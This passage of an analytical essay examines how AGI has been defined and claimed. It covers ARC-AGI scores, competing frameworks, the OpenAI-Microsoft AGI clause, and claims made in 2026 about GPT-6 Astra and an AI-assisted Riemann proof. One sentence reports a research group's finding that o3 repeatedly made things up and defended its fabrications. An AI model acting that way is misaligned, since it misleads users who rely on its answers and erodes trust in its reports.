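ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University had found in 2024 that online workers solved an average of 64% of the public puzzles in up to three attempts, so o3 beat the average worker at either setting. But nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one worker, and o3 failed about 9% of the public ones even at the expensive setting.

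OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for that purpose, but most people don't need such practice. ARC Prize had not been able to test a version of o3 without this training.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone would have to change their intuitions about AI. He thought that earlier models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned, whereas o3 could combine them into a method for solving a new puzzle. But he also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", because it still failed some very easy puzzles. People at OpenAI were cautious too. In *o3 oh my*, a collection of reactions, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that people were reading too much into the score, and that machines have a long history of beating supposedly decisive benchmarks and then disappointing everyone.

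Chollet had said repeatedly before o3 that his benchmark was no proof of AGI, and he had been working on a harder version since 2022. This timing suggests that he was not showing the AI effect when he declared that passing his test was not enough. His criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This very strict combining rule scores a machine by its worst result on anything people find easy and gives no credit for what it does better. KataGo's weakness against the ring attack suggests that such gaps can persist in a machine that is otherwise superhuman.

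The harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and the average test-taker scored about 60%. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30%. The o3 model that OpenAI released publicly in April was different from the one he had tested the previous December. At medium effort, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the score was clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but that a high score would not have been evidence of the opposite. These claims are consistent if a general intelligence must be able to learn simple new rules, because failing the test then counts against a system, while passing it removes only one objection. In Turing's game, by contrast, only a win was informative.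 The post's conclusion depends on accepting this requirement, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need not do, since they allowed general systems to have large gaps.

Both scores are now out of date. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, at 52 cents a puzzle, and 77% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3.

### Cowen and Mollick on o3

On the day of o3's public release, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he thought the model was AGI, "seriously". He was not interested in benchmarks and compared AGI to pornography, alluding to a Supreme Court justice's remark that he knew pornography when he saw it. He invited readers to ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

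A follow-up post, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), gave examples of questions Cowen had asked o3, including why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought human experts would struggle to match its answers, and said he had discussed the first question with the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He admitted that the model could get simple questions wrong, and did not mind if others refused to call it AGI.

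In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus complained that Cowen had ignored every published definition and had not explained what o3 did that earlier models could not. Both complaints are fair. Cowen chose the questions and judged the answers himself, and he kept no score. Marcus cited a test in which o3 got about 87% of additions right, and noted that countless programs get 100%. This is weak evidence against AGI, because many people adding in their heads are also less accurate than a calculator. His stronger evidence came from the research group Transluce, which had found that o3 repeatedly made things up and then defended them.

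Cowen expected less to follow from AGI than most people who announce it do. He wrote that AGI was not much of a social event in itself, that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and that he did not expect share prices to move much, because investors already knew that AI was improving. He accepted that there was a threshold and that o3 had crossed it, but denied that crossing it would matter soon. His remark about prices can't be used to test his view, because a flat market could mean either that AGI changes little or that it changes a great deal and investors saw it coming. The debate over o3 also prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AGI is not a milestone*.

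Ethan Mollick (2025) answered Cowen a few days later in *On Jagged AGI*. He said that with so many competing definitions he did not know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but that "Jagged AGI" was a credible description. He meant a system superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where it works. "Jagged" came from a 2023 paper that Mollick co-wrote about AI's "jagged technological frontier". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

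To show what o3 did well, Mollick asked it in a single request to invent slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, choose the best, plan the shop's finances and marketing, and build it a logo and a website. It finished in under two minutes. To show where it failed, he altered a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The answer to the original riddle is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Mollick's version doesn't mention a father, and the surgeon says only that they can operate. The model still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

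The riddle is weaker evidence than it looks, because several readers of Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, said they had made the same mistake or had assumed that "can" was a misprint for "can't". The wider claim about unevenness doesn't depend on the riddle, since o3's scores on the two ARC benchmarks also support it.

Mollick was less sure than Cowen about the consequences. He wrote that if AI behaves like earlier technologies, organisations will need years to fit it into their work, even if AGI already exists. But o3 could break a goal into steps and use other software to carry them out. A system that can work within human institutions on its own might not need people to integrate it, so it could spread much faster than earlier technologies did. He did not know whether this faster spread would start at a particular level of capability.

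## Attempts to define the threshold in papers and contracts

When Cowen declared that o3 was AGI, Marcus complained that Cowen had ignored every published definition. Those definitions use different criteria and vary in how hard they are to meet. Some describe what a machine can do, others depend partly on the state of the economy, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profits.

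### Jobs and economic value

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. Programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. His examples, reprinted in a Foresight Institute post on the test, came from an American list of job classifications and include paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointing out that humans do all of them.

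*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, ranked this test as even more demanding than one of Goertzel's, in which a robot must enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

Nilsson's test measures what machines can do, so programs could pass it before any employer had used them. But he wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a thousand specialised programs, one for each job, could pass together even if none of them was general. His answer to the objection has a similar weakness, because it takes humanity as a whole to do all the jobs on the list, and no individual does more than a few.

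The list of jobs also depends on the economy at the time it is written. Suppose machines can do 8 of the 20 jobs on a list, or 40%. If employers then automate 5 of those 8 completely, so that nobody works in them, a new list of the jobs people ordinarily do has 15 jobs, of which machines can do 3, or 20%. The fraction has halved even though the machines are no worse, so it measures progress only if the list stays fixed.

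OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the value of work changes when machines take it over. Suppose a machine outperforms people at tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work. If competition cuts the price of those tasks by 90% and customers buy the same amount as before, the tasks now make up only about 13% of the total. At the new prices, the machine no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could solve this by specifying which year's prices to use, but the definition doesn't name a year.

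"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises other problems with OpenAI's charter. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do valuable work but produce no value because the law or public opinion prevents its use. The paper notes that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not mean to include physical work, such as that of roofers' helpers and dishwashers.

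### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The table lists their levels, with the examples they chose in 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
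|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

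Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 an Emerging AGI because they thought it was Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They leave out physical work but require the ability to learn new skills. A system can qualify without being in use, so the rating measures its abilities rather than its effects.

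The grid is most useful for clarifying other people's arguments. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and the OpenAI charter's at Exceptional. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they set the threshold at different levels.

*Levels of AGI* treats its Competent level as the likely threshold because that level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI and might bring rapid social change. The percentiles that define the level refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance, which is a far lower standard on many tasks, since the median adult can't read an X-ray or draft a contract.

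The word "most" is a larger difficulty, because a system's level depends on which tasks are on the list. Suppose a system reaches the median on 45 of 80 tasks, or 56%, and so counts as Competent. If someone adds 20 tasks that involve learning over several weeks, and the system fails them all, its share falls to 45% and it drops a level. Splitting tasks can also change the level, since essays, letters and reports could count as one task or three. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which they left to future work.

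They also divide generality into only two categories, narrow and general, although it varies as much as performance does. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives generality its own scale. At one level, an agent can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains, but the list of domains is still unspecified.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They break the definition down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI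 cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six that were physical or sensory and built ten domains from the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain ten percentage points and divide them among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people know or believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten, losing two points for induction and one for adaptation, which requires a system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. People grade the systems using the best tests available at the time, so two graders can arrive at different totals.

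The last column of the table describes an imaginary system that is perfect except that it can't store any new long-term memories.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | No long-term storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
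| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 90% |

Fourati combined GPT-5's scores by different rules and gives its total as 58%. A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its 57% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still took its scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

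The imaginary system would forget every customer, colleague and correction as soon as a conversation ended. A system that scored nine out of ten in every domain would also total 90%, and it could do most jobs that the forgetful one could not. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example, warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores with it. They use the average to measure progress but count only 100% as AGI, so the forgetful system would not qualify.

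Developers can partly hide a model's lack of long-term memory by having it reread a long record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that is right, adding up scores for the parts is a questionable way to measure the whole, because the total can be high even when one part is very weak.

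Equal weighting is also a problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the framework a major improvement on single benchmarks but objects that a system with no long-term memory can earn nine points for speed. Moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is part of the speed domain, is worth one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

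### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Human ability tests are designed to find differences between people. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, objects that their designers assume everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. The irrelevant sentences exposed the same problem in SQuAD. The theory has this limitation too, because an ability that every adult has to the same degree can't explain why some score higher than others. A machine could therefore score 100% and still lack an ability so common that psychologists never listed it.

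The theory's groupings may not fit machines either. In Krakauer's study, early language models' scores were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are, but that pattern did not last. Human abilities may be a sensible list of things to test, but there is little reason to expect a machine's strengths and weaknesses to group in the same way.

The best argument for borrowing the theory is that psychologists developed it for other purposes. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can drop a domain after seeing a model fail it without openly revising the definition. This protection covers only the list of domains, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and adapted the tests with AI in mind.

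They don't intend the score to predict automation, and they use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They list this separately from AGI, along with AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could do all AI research without people. They say some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

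*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) gives another list of ten faculties. Legg and Morris were among the co-authors. Eight of the faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

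The two lists overlap but treat speed and knowledge differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score and make knowledge a domain of its own. Burnell and colleagues want speed measured but don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, and they treat knowledge as part of memory.

They make two larger changes. They think earlier frameworks lacked robust comparisons with people, so they propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would also report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, without combining these percentiles into a total.

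Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that under this proposal a system would have to match the median on all ten faculties to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues more cautiously describe a system above the median on everything as "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts" and don't call it AGI. Few people are above the median on everything, as with the five skills in the worked example.

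The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Kahn reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The framework's human baseline is the most carefully specified of the three, but the framework can't be used to settle any claim until somebody builds the tests and recruits people to take them.

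### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the word AGI a commercial meaning, whereas the definitions in these papers had no legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' statements about the agreement. The table summarises the versions.

| Date | How AGI would be determined | What depended on it |
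|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | By OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to press reports | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
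| April 2026 | No longer needed | Apparently nothing |

In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter. The deal favoured OpenAI, which got the money without promising to share AGI, the invention it expected to matter most. Microsoft accepted the risk that OpenAI's board would one day end Microsoft's rights.

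The profit figure comes from The Information, a technology publication that reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft, whose rights would last until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. It is a poor definition of intelligence, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI was also far from that figure. Kahn reports that it took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion in cash.

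The reports seem to conflict. Fortune (2025) wrote that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Both accounts could be true if the decision was OpenAI's but the profit figure limited when it could declare AGI. Nobody outside the companies can check this without the contract.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end revenue sharing, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models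 and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

These terms protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer act alone and Microsoft would lose much less from a declaration. OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to seek one. The announcement did not identify the experts or the standard they would apply, so the dispute over the definition had passed to a panel that outsiders could not evaluate.

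In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that its own agreement with OpenAI still held. The statement said "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," which confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but it did not give that definition.

The clause appears to have ended two months later. On 27 April OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. The announcement doesn't say outright that the clause had ended, but Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both read it that way.

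OpenAI gained a limit on what it owed and permission to sell all its services through any cloud provider, which it might otherwise have needed an AGI declaration to obtain. Microsoft gained payments that an AGI declaration could not stop. An analyst quoted by Foley thought Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI as it worked more closely with Anthropic. Under the published terms, Brockman's mention of "the AGI era" that September no longer affected what either company owed the other.

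### Bringing the definition nearer

In the AI effect, people raise the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it. Critics accuse AI companies of lowering the standard so that their products can meet it. The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)* follows definitions from Turing onward and concludes that they have "inched toward the measurable, practical, and achievable".

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter had required AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", whereas Altman's description required only that it equal them in "many fields". Judging by the exam results OpenAI claimed for GPT-4, that model could arguably have met the new description two years before Altman wrote it.

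OpenAI did not formally replace the charter's wording, though, and Altman told Bloomberg at about the same time that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". This left the company with a strict definition and a loose one. While the AGI clause lasted, OpenAI also had a financial reason to prefer the loose one, but the reported profit figure and later the expert panel would have made that definition hard to use.

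The removal of physical work is weaker evidence that the threshold has been lowered. Nilsson's test included dishwashers and cleaners, while Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks and concede that machines lag behind at them. But Legg was describing AGI in terms of cognitive tasks long before any company sold language models. DeepMind's 2026 framework also counts against the claim of a general lowering, since a system would need strong results in learning and social cognition to do well on it.

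A change of definition can be legitimate even when it makes the standard easier to meet. Astronomers, for example, redefined "planet" in 2006 after they found other bodies like Pluto. AI researchers have learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence and that a system can write well without remembering what it did the day before, and their definitions should reflect this. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise theirs, because some human faculties may turn out not to matter in machines and machines may have faculties that people lack.

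The astronomers who reclassified Pluto announced the change, gave their reasons and applied the new rule to every known body, and they had no money at stake. A company that redefines AGI shortly before announcing it has a much harder case to make, especially if the announcement reduces what it owes a partner. It also can't use the new definition to settle old forecasts. If someone predicted in 2018 that AGI, as the charter defines it, would arrive by 2025, a system that could handle hard problems in many fields did not prove them right.

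## The claims of 2026 that AGI or superintelligence has arrived

Most of the people who announced in 2026 that AGI or superintelligence had arrived did not use any of the many published definitions. The table lists the four choices behind each claim, to the extent that the claimants made them.

| Claim | Measure | Reference human | Combining rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: four academics say AGI exists | Conversation, then expert-level problems | An individual person | Evidence adds up, and no single test decides | People must rethink their place in the world |
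| March: Huang says "we've achieved AGI" | Building a company worth $1 billion | In effect, a very successful founder | One task | None stated |
| September: Brockman and Huang say AGI is here | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| November: Musk says superintelligence has arrived | One mathematical proof | Not stated | One result is enough | The "singularity" |

### The comment in Nature

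The February claim came from four academics who had spent a year discussing the question at UC San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, using a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that people should look for general intelligence in machines the way they look for it in each other. People infer that a colleague is intelligent from how she talks and solves problems, without examining her brain, because intelligence is the best explanation.

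Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the comment's three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which includes GPT-4.5's result in the 2025 Turing test. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and didn't require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

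The comment sensibly uses an individual person as the reference human. This avoids comparing one machine with everything humanity can do, and Chen complained that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. But the tiers fit less well. They treat olympiad problems as stronger evidence than conversation because fewer people can solve them, and Moravec's paradox is a reason not to rank tasks for machines that way. A system could reach the expert tier and still fail at something nearly every adult does, such as learning a job over several months. Under the comment's initial definition, such failures matter as much as olympiad medals.

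Much of the comment replies to objections. Chen and colleagues accept that language models make things up, but point out that people have false memories too. They argue that the models can be intelligent without starting anything on their own, because people would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it only ever responded to questions. Some critics object that children learn from far fewer examples, and Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed only one. The two masters do play equally well, but this doesn't answer someone like Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the speed of learning and would therefore consider the second master more intelligent.

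Chen and colleagues had more trouble with the objection about bodies. They called it an anthropocentric bias and pointed out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story replied that they had themselves defined AGI by what humans can do. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI in their sense if controlling a body is one of the core human abilities. Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding physical skills from the definition, as Morris and colleagues did, but they would have to do so at the start, not in response to the objection. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they had missed the reason people care about bodies, which is that general intelligence may require acting on the world and adapting to the results. Hawking is a poor counterexample to that, since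 he had a body and pursued his own goals.

Maudlin made the most important criticism. He accepted that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but said that a good inference uses all the available evidence, including how the behaviour came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit. Engineers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so human-sounding prose is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a stranger.

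This objection is right about conversation, but it is weaker against the expert tier. Imitation explains why a model writes like a person much better than it explains how a model solves a new olympiad problem with no published solution. Maudlin would still say that a large enough table of answers could solve it, but nobody can build that table. For existing machines, it is more useful to ask how much the problems differ from anything in the training data.

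*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in Nature, makes a stronger version of the objection. Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues treat both the human mind and language models as black boxes, when only the mind is one. He says engineers know how language models work because they built them to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and that this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

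It seems that no machine could meet that standard, however capable it was, because everything a computer does can be fully explained by its program and inputs. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The mechanism is also less well understood than Vannacci suggests. "Predicts the next token" describes what a model was trained to do, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from an olympiad problem to a correct proof. Bergen, one of the four, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

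The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to asking whether machines have reached human-level intelligence, on the grounds that such intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence. Readers who would accept that language models have some general intelligence may well resist the headline for this reason. Chen and colleagues claim less in their comment than the term suggests. They conclude that people will have to rethink their standing, as they did after Copernicus and Darwin, and they treat profitability and perfect reliability as irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent.

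### Huang and the billion-dollar company

Kahn reports that in March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang of NVIDIA when AGI would arrive, defining it as an AI that could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Fridman suggested a range of five to twenty years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company could later lose its value, because Fridman had said a billion but "you didn't say forever".

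Anyone could check whether Fridman's definition had been met, but Kahn mentions no company that met it. It is a strange test of general intelligence. Almost nobody has built a company worth a billion dollars, so failing the test is no evidence that a system falls short of ordinary people. Passing would be weak evidence too if the company may fail soon afterwards, because a valuation depends partly on luck and investors' mood. An AI could pass with a single popular app and still be unable to do most of what a competent manager does.

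Later in the interview, Huang rated the same technology much lower. He said the odds of 100,000 OpenClaw agents building NVIDIA were "zero percent". OpenClaw agents are programs that use models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to carry out tasks. His two statements are consistent, since NVIDIA was worth more than $4 trillion and he had run it for 33 years, but they show how much the first depended on Fridman's wording. Most headlines quoted only the first statement.

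### What OpenAI said about Astra

Huang made his second claim in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. News coverage tended to merge statements from three sources. OpenAI described the model as "a generational leap in capability", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Huang, whose company is a major partner of OpenAI, then posted that AGI had arrived.

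Brockman was more cautious than the headlines. He said that in a few years people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with Astra. This forecast of what people will call Astra resembles Turing's prediction about how people would come to speak of machines thinking, and it could come true even if nobody ever agrees on a test. In a separate interview cited by the AGI Society, Brockman gave his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On a podcast not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

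To support his claim, Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. But speed is different from ability. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He still found it useful because it let him get more done.

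### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Brockman also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize had launched in March. The two earlier versions showed the solver a few worked examples of each puzzle. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver enters an unfamiliar environment, similar to a simple video game, with no instructions. It has to try actions, see what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. As with the earlier puzzles, memorised answers are of little use.

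The format also explains why Astra's score depended so heavily on the harness. In an interactive test, a model receives a long series of requests for its next action, each with the latest state of the game. With a provider adapter made for OpenAI's models, Astra could continue from the conclusions it had already reached about the game, and it scored 99.9%. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. That harness kept a record of the moves but did not carry Astra's reasoning over from one turn to the next.

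The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for ranking Astra against other companies' models because it treats every model the same. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare Astra with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The 37-point gap is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between models on this benchmark, because changing the surrounding software can affect the score more than changing the model.

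ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. This is a strong result, with a clear measure and a clear human reference. ARC Prize still wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI," and had warned that saturating the benchmark, or scoring so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between systems, would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

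In the same article, his colleague Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by, so the public evidence could not establish AGI however high the scores went. A long and unsuccessful search for easy tasks that Astra fails would answer Walsh's criticism, but answering Johnson's would first require a stable definition.

### Astra against older tests

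The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed before it existed, which is a good method because nobody could have chosen them to suit the model. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest tests, Turing's game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other tests need a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee.

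Astra's scores on newer benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the computer use that Brockman had emphasised, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures come from the company, and without human baselines they can't show whether Astra had reached human level, but they make it hard to say that it was equally good at everything.

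The Society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The solution was therefore only weak evidence of Astra's abilities, though it was evidence of what OpenAI could build.

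Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, had drawn it up at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The harder ones include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

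Their standard is much clearer than Huang's or Brockman's because it has a list of tasks, a date and a rule for combining the results. Its weakness is the human it uses for comparison. Marcus says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that ordinary people could do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people could do others. Probably nobody alive could do eight of the ten, so a system that managed six might already be more versatile than any individual. Passing would be impressive, but a system could fail and still be well above human level by most other definitions.

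### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November claim rested on a better-documented achievement than any of the others. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only when the input is a negative even integer or a complex number with real part ½. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had proved many results that assumed it, but nobody had found a proof of the hypothesis itself.

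On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof was a library of 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times predicted in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that the checking would take weeks, but it took about a day.

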